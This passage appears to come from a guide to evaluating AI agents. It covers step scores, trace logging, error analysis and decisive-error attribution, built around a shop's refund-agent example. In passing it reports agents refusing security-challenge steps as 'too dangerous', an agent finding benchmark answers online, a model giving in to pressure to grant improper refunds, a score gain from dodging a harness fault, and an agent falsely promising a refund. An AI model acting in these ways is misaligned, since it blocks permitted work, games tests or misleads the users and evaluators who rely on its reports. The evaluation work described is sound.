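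A step can also be harder simply because it belongs to a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple calculations. The model attempted each chain eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as a 48-step task that began with the same 24 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. A follow-up experiment traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. For a second model, being asked for more answers also seemed to matter. These tasks involved no tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

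Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make an agent's error rate seem to fall during a run. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half its tasks and 95% in the other half. It completes 67% of 20-step tasks on average, which would suggest 0.67², or 45%, for 40 steps. The actual figure is 54%, because the extra steps barely reduce success on the easy tasks. Ord first proposed a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but later concluded that the rate declines within a task. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish such a decline, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves.

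### The model against 23,392 runs

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports 23,392 runs of ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. With the standard scaffold, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones (at least two hours).

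The researchers conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Their prediction treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long tasks is 0.758⁴, or 33%, but its actual rate was 22.2%.

By the same calculation, however, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks and four did better. On long tasks, only two did worse and eight did better, including DeepSeek V3, which completed 84.8% instead of the predicted 74%. All ten beat the prediction on very long tasks, if each of those counts as eight short ones.

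However, the agents could have beaten the prediction without recovering from errors, because raising an average to a power makes the prediction too low, as in the example with easy and hard tasks. Human time is also a poor substitute for the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

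Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline to errors that cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But when a single error ruins a run, clustering alone slows the decline, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs and more runs have none. The decline is faster only if later steps are harder or repairs are rarer in long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The shop can use the formula for a rough estimate, but it still has to run its long tasks from start to finish.

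### Scoring one refund in several ways

Suppose that the refund tool now rejects any amount above what the customer paid. A customer gives the order number and postcode in the first message, and the agent produces this run:

| Step | The model's response | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_order(4471)` | One lamp: list price $80, paid $72, shipping $6; return received |
| 2 | `read_policy("refunds")` | Price paid, without shipping |
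| 3 | `read_policy("refunds")` | The same text |
| 4 | `issue_refund(4471, 80.00)` | Rejected: more than the customer paid |
| 5 | `issue_refund(4471, 72.00)` | Refund created |
| 6 | `verify_identity(4471, postcode)` | Match |
| 7 | Message to the customer: $72 is on its way | Conversation ends |

The final database is correct, so a grader that checks only the outcome passes the run. Step scores give very different results:

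| Score | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Calls to a tool the task still needs ÷ all calls | 5/6 = 83% |
| Tool and arguments | Calls with the right tool and arguments ÷ all calls | 4/6 = 67% |
| Required tools | At least half of the expected tools called | Pass |
| Required order | Successful identity check before any refund | Fail |
| Milestones | Sum of the weights of the milestones reached | 0.7 |
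| Reference path | Steps matched before the first mismatch ÷ steps in the reference | 1/6 = 17% |
| Path efficiency | Steps in the shortest good run ÷ steps taken | 5/7 = 71% |
| Step labels | Steps a judge labels as correct ÷ all steps | 3/7 = 43% |

Scoring tool choice and arguments separately shows whether an agent picked the wrong tool or entered the wrong amount. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) does this for phone agents by reporting how often the type of action is right and how often the whole action is right. An argument check also needs a sensible tolerance. Anthropic's example of a refund test accepts any amount up to 100, so an $80 refund would pass.

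Rules about required actions can be lenient or strict. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts a correct answer only if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. The refund run called all four, so this rule misses the late identity check. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) is much stricter, requiring the agent to carry out every requested step exactly once and do nothing blocked, cancelled or unrequested. For refunds, the shop also needs a rule that the identity check comes before the payment, because the check is useless once the money has gone.

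Milestones measure how far a run got, whatever route it took. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six parts, give each a weight w, and add up the weights of the parts that the agent completed:

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where m is 1 for a completed part and 0 otherwise. The 0.7 in the table comes from weights of 0.1 for finding the order, 0.1 for reading the policy, 0.3 for checking the customer's identity before paying, 0.4 for refunding $72 and 0.1 for telling the customer. The run misses only the 0.3.

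When code can't detect the milestones, a judge can look for them. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge labels each step of a computer-use run with the subgoal it targets and whether it advances or completes that subgoal. A subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it, so an agent keeps the credit even if it later undoes the work.

Comparing a run with a single reference path is easy to automate but often unfair. *UI-S1* (2025) divides the number of successful steps by the number in an expert's run. The refund run scores 17% because it reads the policy at step 2, where the six-step reference checks the customer's identity. If counting stops at the first mismatch, an agent that read the policy early but did everything else correctly would also score 17%. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces this problem by merging several people's recorded paths through the same task into a graph. An agent passes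 if its actions follow a path through the graph to the end.

The table gives the definition of path efficiency from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The metric is useful for comparing the resources that successful runs used, but it is a weak predictor of whether a run will succeed. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install research software, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro took the most steps, about 58 per task, and did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which took 44.5. Step counts also depend on how much an agent does in one step. Grok-4.20 issued only about 10 commands per task, but they contained 115 smaller ones.

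Judges can grade the whole path or each step. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) has a judge rate the path from 1 to 5 and converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 with (rating − 1)/4. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels each step +1 if it is correct and helpful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the refund run, a judge could reasonably give +1 to steps 1, 2 and 7, 0 to steps 3 and 6, and −1 to steps 4 and 5.

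Such labels are hard to assign automatically. Fan and colleagues had experts label 8,509 steps, and pairs of experts agreed on 89.1% of them. The best of 20 models matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps but found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of runs. Overall, the models rated steps too favorably and had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

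A progress score instead estimates how much a step changes the chance of success:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance before it.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates the chance of success partway through a run from a small set of other runs of the same task. Suppose the grader requires an identity check before payment, and 70% of earlier runs in the same position as the refund agent before step 5 went on to pass. Paying at step 5 without that check reduces the chance of passing from 70% to zero, so the step scores −0.7, even though the amount is right.

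### Testing one step on its own

The shop can measure how often the agent pays too early without repeating the whole refund. It can save the context just before the decision, here after step 2, and sample the model's next action 50 times. The harness grades each proposed action without carrying it out. An action passes if it looks up further details or checks the customer's identity, and fails if it issues a refund. If the model tries to issue a refund in 6 of the 50 samples, the error rate at this point is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%.

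A single-step test removes the variation that comes from earlier steps, the tools and the simulated customer. It also takes little compute, since each sample needs only one model response. It is therefore a good way to compare two versions of an instruction such as "verify the customer before any refund". The shop can also edit the saved context, much as Sinha and colleagues edited their histories. For example, it can add a failed attempt to refund $80 and measure whether the model becomes more likely to make another mistake.

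The test doesn't measure how often the agent reaches this decision, or what it does next. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent ask for identification at the start of every conversation. The saved context, in which the agent has read the order and policy without checking the customer's identity, may then never occur. A poor result on the test would hardly matter, and the test would miss any new problem in the opening messages. The shop should save fresh contexts from full runs of each new version, including failed runs.

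Starting from a clean context can also make an agent look better than it is. In Zhao's 48-step runs, the model made many more errors in the second half than in the first. When Zhao gave it the correct value at step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. A saved context should therefore keep the whole history, including irrelevant tool results and the agent's own mistakes.

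### Whether to grade the path

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because this can reject valid solutions, and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers, instead emphasizes testing intermediate actions, such as whether a coding agent runs the tests before it declares a job finished. Its sample test asks an agent about the weather and fails it if it answers without searching the web. The paper's main argument is that an overall score can move by a few points without showing why.

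The two positions overlap. Mullen and Gunderman also warn against rigid tool sequences in complex tasks, where they prefer a judge or another flexible check of the result. They consider tests of whole tasks a necessary complement. Anthropic's own refund test requires three tool calls, including the identity check, but doesn't specify their order. Neither side proposes failing an agent that handled a refund correctly because it read the policy before looking up the order.

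A test should require an action if skipping it would be wrong even when the final result is correct. The identity check is the clearest example. Staying within permissions is another, because an agent that opens a stranger's order while looking for the right one exposes private data without changing the refunds table. A test can also limit the number of steps to control cost, but the limit should leave room for the agent to correct a mistake. Anthropic's example sets it at ten turns.

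The test can usually state such requirements as conditions instead of a sequence. Order lookup, identity check and policy reading can come in six orders before the refund. A fixed sequence accepts only one of them, while "identity check before refund" accepts all six and still rejects the run in the table. Inferring the conditions from what agents usually do is risky. For some tasks, *One Step at a Time* defines the expected tools as those that most correct runs used. If most refund runs reached the right outcome without an identity check, that method would drop the check from the requirements.

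### Do step scores predict success?

In Fan and colleagues' data from τ²-bench, 48.0% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, compared with 8.0% in successful runs. Part of that gap comes from the labelling rule, which also counts later steps that depend on an error as wrong. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, so a run can consist mostly of correct steps and still fail.

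Averages of step scores can also favour a weak agent. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models in the dataset, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it gave up early on hard tasks, where a model that kept going would have made more errors.

Studies of agents that operate phones and computers find a loose link between matching a reference action at each step and completing tasks. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, explain that several actions may be right at a given step, but the usual test accepts only the one that a person demonstrated. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compares six models. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched the reference on 54.5% of steps and completed 52.0% of tasks on a working phone system, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched it on 56.7% of steps but completed only 13.0%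 of tasks. Across the six models, step matching accounted for 48% of the variation in task success (R² = 0.48), but with so few models, this correlation could be due to chance.

Better step tests seem to predict success more accurately. A "semi-online" test, in which the model continues from its own earlier responses instead of the expert's, raised R² to 0.62 in the same comparison. *UI-S1* reports 0.93 for a test of this kind and only weak correlations for tests with a fixed history. *OpenCUA* (2025) accepts several correct actions at each step and finds a clear relationship with success on whole tasks when agents have at most 15 steps. It attributes this limit to agents having more chances to recover from a bad step when they are allowed more steps. *UItron* (2025) similarly points out that some tests fail the whole task after one mismatch, while a live environment would let the agent correct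 itself.

Step scores can also help to choose between several attempts. Fan and colleagues generated eight answers to each of a set of GAIA questions and had models choose one. At least one of the eight answers was right for 77.4% of questions. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, it chose the right answer for 56.6% of questions. This rose to 64.2% when it used its step labels to choose among the attempts it had judged successful. The same change raised Gemini 3 Flash's result only from 56.6% to 58.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the gains about four questions for DeepSeek and one for Gemini.

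Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain a progress score without any step labels or a separate judge. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely, with an earlier version of the same model:

score = β × ln(probability of the action after training / probability before training)

where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, if training raised the probability of checking the customer's identity at some point from 0.2 to 0.6, that action scores ln 3, or 1.1. If it lowered the probability of paying immediately from 0.3 to 0.1, paying scores −1.1. In practice the method scores each token and then combines the results. Oh and colleagues prove that the score equals the action's expected advantage over the average action at that point, provided that training has reached its optimum. They acknowledge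 that this assumption is hard to check for published models.

They tested how well the score separates successful from failed runs on τ²-bench, using AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| Model that produced the runs | Airline: progress score | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Retail: progress score | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
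| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

The progress score did better than the judge for three of the four models on airline tasks, but worse for three of the four on retail tasks. These figures come from one run of each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, so the smaller differences mean little. For each use, Oh and colleagues also chose the way of combining token scores that worked best, though they report that a single fixed method still did better than the simpler alternatives.

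Using the score to pick the best of eight attempts raised success on the airline tasks from an average of 34.5% to 48.0% for Gemma4-4B and from 64.8% to 72.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. On AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks, the chosen attempts did slightly worse than a single run at temperature 0. The method also needs token probabilities from both versions of the model. Developers of commercial models rarely release the earlier version, so a team using a commercial model would have to rely on a judge or on rules such as "identity check before refund".

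## Recording runs and classifying failures

A rule such as "identity check before refund" catches only failures that somebody anticipated. To find others, the shop has to record every run in detail and read what its agent did.

### What a trace should contain

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record of a run into what the agent received, what happened in the loop, and what came out, including the grading. For the lamp refund, the harness should save:

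| Part of the record | For the lamp refund | Example of a question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt of every model call | Instructions, tool descriptions and history as the model received them | Was the refund policy still in the context? |
| Versions and settings | Model, host, scaffold, tools, simulated customer | Did something change since the last test? |
| Model output | Messages, tool calls, any available reasoning | Did the model intend to refund $80, or mistype it? |
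| Tool inputs and outputs | `issue_refund(4471, 72.00)` and the full reply, including errors | Did the agent ignore an error? |
| Times | Start and end of every call | Did a slow tool use up the time limit? |
| Cost | Tokens and price of every call | Did the agent read the policy ten times? |
| State before and after | Copies of the shop's database | Did the customer get the money? |
| Grading | The grader's version, input, verdict and reasons | Is the grader at fault? |

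The exact prompt is hard to save because parts of it come from the task, the scaffold and the model provider. A model's name isn't enough to identify the version tested. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the host Together AI began serving an updated version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day it came out, so tests from before and after that day measured different models. They also warn that a scaffold may hit a provider's rate limit and stop without reporting the error. If the trace doesn't contain the error, the run looks like a wrong answer.

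Full error messages can also reveal faults in the test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that AgentHarm's error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

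### Spans and shared formats

Most tracing tools store a run as nested *spans*. A span is the record of one operation, with its start, end, inputs and outputs, and it can contain other spans. A refund run in which the payment service is down might look like this:

```
lamp refund                               21.4 s
  steps 1 to 4                             7.8 s
  step 5                                  11.8 s
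    model call                             1.8 s
    issue_refund(4471, 72.00)             10.0 s   error
      request to payment service           5.0 s   timeout
      request to payment service           5.0 s   timeout
  step 6                                   1.8 s
    model call                             1.8 s
```

The model received one error at step 5, but the inner spans show that the refund tool tried twice, which risks a double payment. A plain list of messages would not show the second attempt.

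The outermost span groups related work. In the workshop *Ship Real Agents* (Voss, 2026), a financial agent researches a company in one turn and writes a report in the next. Voss puts both turns inside one parent span so that a developer can compare the report with the research behind it.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing ordinary software, provides the basic structure of spans, but tools can share traces only if they also use the same names for the contents. In Voss's workshop, a set of additions called OpenInference provides names for prompts, responses, models, token counts and tools. OpenTelemetry now has its own naming conventions for language models and agents, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that companies have begun to adopt them. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues were still calling for standard formats because the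 many new analysis tools couldn't easily exchange logs.

A shared format makes switching tools easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a trace is complete. The shop's harness still has to attach the database copies and the grader's verdict to each trace. Huo and colleagues add that tracing platforms are usually separate from the software that runs a team's tests, so developers who find a problem in a trace rarely write an automatic check for it.

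### Reading runs and taking notes

*Error analysis* means reading a sample of runs, noting what went wrong in each, grouping the notes into categories and counting the notes in each category. The person reading the runs should first decide what a good result is. Voss's financial agent has to help someone decide whether to buy a stock, so a thorough summary without a recommendation is a failure.

The sample should include passed runs as well as failed ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking especially at tasks with mixed results, runs that ended near a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. Such a sample helps find problems, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

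For each failed run, the reader writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong, since later problems often follow from it. In one of Voss's runs, the agent researched Apple properly, then took "write a report" as an instruction to create a file. The notebook it was running in didn't allow that, so the user never received a proper report. Someone who read only the final answer might have tried to improve the research, when the fix was to tell the agent in the prompt to put the report in its reply.

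Agents often correct their own mistakes, so the first thing wrong in a run isn't always what made it fail. If the refund agent mistypes the order number, gets "not found" and then enters it correctly, the typo didn't cause a later failure. *AgentRx* (2026) therefore classifies each run by the earliest failure the agent doesn't recover from. A first reading of the run gives only a plausible candidate for that step, which has to be tested separately.

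The categories should come from the notes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against starting with headings such as "planning" and "tool use" before reading any traces, because its author's early list left out the failures that later dominated the project. A common recommendation is to read at least 100 traces, though the book points out that nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number. Probability gives the recommendation some support, since a type of failure that makes up 5% of the total has a 13% chance of being absent from a random sample of 40 failed runs, but only a 0.6% chance of being absent from 100.

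### Forty failed refunds

Suppose the refund agent passes 160 of 200 test runs. A developer and a member of the support team read the 40 failures together and sort their notes into seven groups. They also give each kind of agent error a weight for the harm it would do to a real customer or the shop:

| First thing wrong | Runs | Harm | Runs × harm | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives up when the customer doesn't know the order number | 12 | 1 | 12 | Add a search by name and postcode |
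| Agent refunds the wrong amount on an order paid partly by gift card | 9 | 2 | 18 | Clarify the policy; calculate the amount in code |
| Agent promises the money after the refund tool times out | 7 | 5 | 35 | Check for the refund before the closing message |
| Agent pays before checking the customer's identity | 2 | 10 | 20 | Make the refund tool require the check |
| Simulated customer gives the wrong postcode | 5 | – | – | Correct the customer's instructions |
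| Grader rejects a correct refund | 4 | – | – | Correct the grader |
| Unclear | 1 | – | – | Ask another reader |

The missing order numbers would come first if the shop ranked problems by frequency alone. Voss recommends multiplying frequency by severity, which here puts the false promises first and the missing order numbers last. The severity weights are a matter of judgement. If the shop gave a payment without an identity check a weight of 20, that problem would move to the top. Such payments are also easy to prevent in code, so the shop has little reason to delay the fix.

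The counts are rough too. Twelve of 40 is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 47%. For the seven false promises, the interval is about 7% to 33%. Both intervals are too narrow if many of the runs repeat the same few tasks, so the table should ideally count tasks as well.

Nine of the 40 failures weren't the agent's fault. If the shop drops the five runs with a faulty simulated customer and counts the four rejected refunds as passes, the score rises from 80% to 164 out of 195, or 84%. But this correction is biased because it checks only the failures for mistakes. A simulated customer can also make a task too easy, and a grader can accept a bad run.

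The two readers therefore also check 20 of the 160 passed runs, chosen at random. In two of these runs, the agent opened a stranger's order while looking for the right one. None of the graders tests for this. The estimate for all 160 passed runs is about 16 such cases, with a 95% interval of 2 to 51. This could be the agent's most common serious fault, but it doesn't appear among the 40 failures.

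Fixing one category of failure can make another grow. The 12 runs that ended because of an order number never reached the payment service. Once the agent can find those orders, more runs may reach it and end in a false promise. The shop should repeat the whole test after each important fix and read a new sample of runs.

### Reading the runs behind a better score

A higher score deserves the same scrutiny. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, describes Buleandra's test of two models on a data-analysis agent. The newer model scored nine points higher, a gain that looked worth reporting to Anthropic's researchers. Buleandra read the traces first and found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is often sensible, but here it also avoided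 a fault in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared.

Arize sells tools for inspecting traces, and it doesn't describe the fault or report the size of the remaining gain in its account. But the same thing could easily happen to the shop. Suppose its test database crashes whenever a query returns more than 100 orders. A new model that retrieves only a customer's latest five orders would avoid the crash and score higher, even if it was no better at refunds.

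Repeating the runs wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the newer model did score higher in that harness and more runs would only have made the difference more certain. Comparing the two versions' traces side by side, on tasks where their results differed, is more useful because it shows where they diverge.

### A shared list of failures

Some researchers have tried to write a single list of failures that applies to many systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the best known of these lists, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It covers systems in which several agents share the work, such as one agent writing code and another reviewing it.

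Six experts first read 150 traces from five systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They named failures as they found them rather than using preset categories, compared the names across systems, and continued until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure. This took each expert over 20 hours. In each of three rounds, three annotators then labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. During this process the list shrank from 18 kinds of failure to 14, and agreement in the final rounds reached a kappa of 0.88.

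OpenAI's o1 model then helped label all 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77 when its prompt included worked examples, and 0.58 when it did not.

| Category | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%); not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
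| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found rather than of runs, and one run can contribute several failures. They also reflect o1's labeling mistakes. Compared with the experts' labels, about one in six of o1's labels was wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the failures the experts marked. Most of the traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's agents fail in each way.

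MAST's categories have also changed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version, in which the first category was "specification issues" and the shares were 42%, 37% and 21%. The paper objects that MAST concentrates on design faults, such as ambiguous prompts and weak checks, and says a system can have silent failures in addition to these. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

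MAST has nevertheless been useful for choosing what to change. ChatDev, one of the systems in the study, has agents that play the roles of a software company's staff. One agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%, both with the same underlying model. In a later post with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used MAST to describe how agents fail at managing IT systems, where the existing benchmark reported only a success rate.

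For the refund agent, MAST's list works better as a second check, after the shop has made its own categories, to find kinds of failure that the shop's readers may have overlooked. MAST's labels are too general to replace the shop's own. A developer who sees "Incorrect verification" wouldn't know from the label to look for the refund record after a timeout.

### How well readers agree

MAST's kappa of 0.88 is unusually high, but it comes from only 15 traces, labelled by people who had just discussed the definitions. A further round on two systems that the experts hadn't used to build the list gave 0.79. Other projects found more disagreement. The annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began with a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because they disagreed on borderline cases and read narrow categories differently. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate panels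 of three people labelled the same 182 failed runs and reached 0.66.

According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), readers can easily agree on whether an agent's code contradicts its report, but not on whether the agent thought deeply enough. The shop's categories should therefore describe things a reader can point to in the trace. Two people can label the same 20 failures separately, then compare their labels to find which categories need a clearer definition.

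Some of the disagreement comes from forcing every run into one category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because causes often interact. The shop could do the same and keep one main label per run for the counts.

### Letting models read the traces

A team with thousands of runs can't read them all. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets the team write a rubric for one kind of behaviour and uses a language model to flag the traces that match. Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for the same purpose.

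Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout to find out why agents had done worse than expected on a set of security challenges. In some of the weak runs, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many ways. The researchers then had a model sort each trace into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the model sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of classifying the trace, so they stated its task more clearly. They recommend asking the model to explain its decision and cite the relevant passage before it gives a label, and checking some of the traces it didn't flag.

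The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied this method on a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 search 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks for six kinds of behaviour. One was an environmental barrier, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, and another was a failed or misused tool:

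| Benchmark | Barrier: failed runs | Barrier: successful runs | Tool failure: failed runs | Tool failure: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56% | 2% | 32% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 40% | 11% | 90% | 84% |

Kapoor and colleagues summarise the first column as roughly 40% of failed tasks. The successful runs are just as important for interpreting these figures. Tool failures occurred in nearly every failed SciCode run, but they also occurred in every successful run, so their frequency doesn't show that they were the main cause of failure. On AssistantBench, the large gap in barriers between failed and successful runs is partly due to the rubric, which flagged only runs without a final answer, and such runs were very unlikely to succeed.

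The search also found problems that weren't visible in the scores. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent came across the stored answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In two of the three examples the study describes, the agent carried on without using the answer, so not all eight runs were cheating. The search also revealed the scaffold whose worked examples included real τ-bench airline tasks. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on tests with it and had to discard the results.

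To check GPT-5's flags, people read samples of the traces it had marked:

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Flags checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Verified its results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench airline | Broke an instruction | 36 | 94% |

These checks measure how many of GPT-5's flags were right, but not how many cases it missed. They also don't cover the rubric for environmental barriers, so they don't support the 40% figure. The models in the study, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, and newer agents may hit different barriers or find ways around the old ones.

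When a model labels failures, its errors may not cancel out over many traces. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared model and human labels for failures in written reasoning and found that the models erred consistently in one direction. A team that uses a model to count failures should therefore correct the counts for the model's error rates, as it would with any other judge.

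Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the leaderboard, used Docent to look for faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline set, starting with tasks that agents almost never passed. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, about as many as Cuadron and colleagues had found. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

They also examined 13 of the remaining tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, though 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

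Flagging and categorizing a problem in a run doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded without it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that removing a barrier might have rescued a run, or might only have exposed the agent's next mistake. To find out, they would have had to restore the agent and its environment to the moment of the failure, correct the problem and let the run continue, which they couldn't afford to do.

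## Finding the step that caused a failure

Correcting a suspected mistake and continuing the run from there takes time, so a developer first needs a good guess about which step to correct. The cause often lies earlier than the step where the failure becomes visible, even though that step is the natural one to suspect.

The *decisive error* in a failed run is the earliest error that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Correcting an error means replacing the agent's action at that step with a right one, keeping everything before it, and letting the agent continue from there.

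### Where a failure starts and where it shows

Suppose the shop has given its agent a search by postcode, for customers who don't know their order number. A customer has returned the lamp from order 4471 and kept a second lamp from order 4480. The agent produces this run:

| Step | The model's response | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message asking for the postcode | The customer gives it |
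| 2 | `find_orders(postcode)` | 4471: lamp, return received 9 October; 4480: lamp, no return |
| 3 | `look_up_order(4480)` | One lamp: paid $80; no return received |
| 4 | `verify_identity(4480, postcode)` | Match |
| 5 | `read_policy("refunds")` | Price paid, once the item is back |
| 6 | Message: the shop will refund the lamp once it arrives | The customer gives up |

The agent makes the decisive error at step 3, when it opens the wrong order, 4480, although the search results show which lamp the customer returned. Everything it does from step 4 on is correct for that order. The failure becomes visible at step 6, when the agent refuses a refund that the customer is owed. A developer who read only the last message might tell the agent to be more generous with refunds, which wouldn't stop it from opening wrong orders.

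Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, define the step they are looking for roughly like this:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τₜ) = 1

Here τₜ is the run that results from correcting step t, and Z is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Taking the smallest t matters because correcting any one of several steps may make the run succeed. For example, at step 6 the agent could still have gone back to the search results and found the right order.

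The step also has to be an error. Asking for the postcode at step 1 wasn't an error, even though asking for the order number instead would probably have prevented the problem. Without this condition, the first step of almost any run would qualify, because a good enough replacement can help the agent avoid later problems. The formula also treats the result of a correction as fixed, but a real agent may succeed on one rerun and fail on the next.

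*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved one ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the two and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the retrieved table, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The decisive error is the comparison at step 16, even though the wrong number appears at step 19.

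Later steps can look worse than the error that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In one of its traces, a wrong click takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's next steps are failed attempts to recover. Anyone looking for the most obviously bad step would pick one of those attempts. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, as Huo and colleagues point out, while an agent can carry on without one.

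### Several causes, or none

Some runs contain two errors, either of which would have caused a failure, so neither step is decisive on its own. Suppose the agent wrongly includes shipping and tries to refund $78, the refund tool times out, and the agent promises the money anyway. If the developer corrects only the amount, the customer still gets nothing, and if the developer corrects only the response to the timeout, the customer gets $78, which is the wrong amount.

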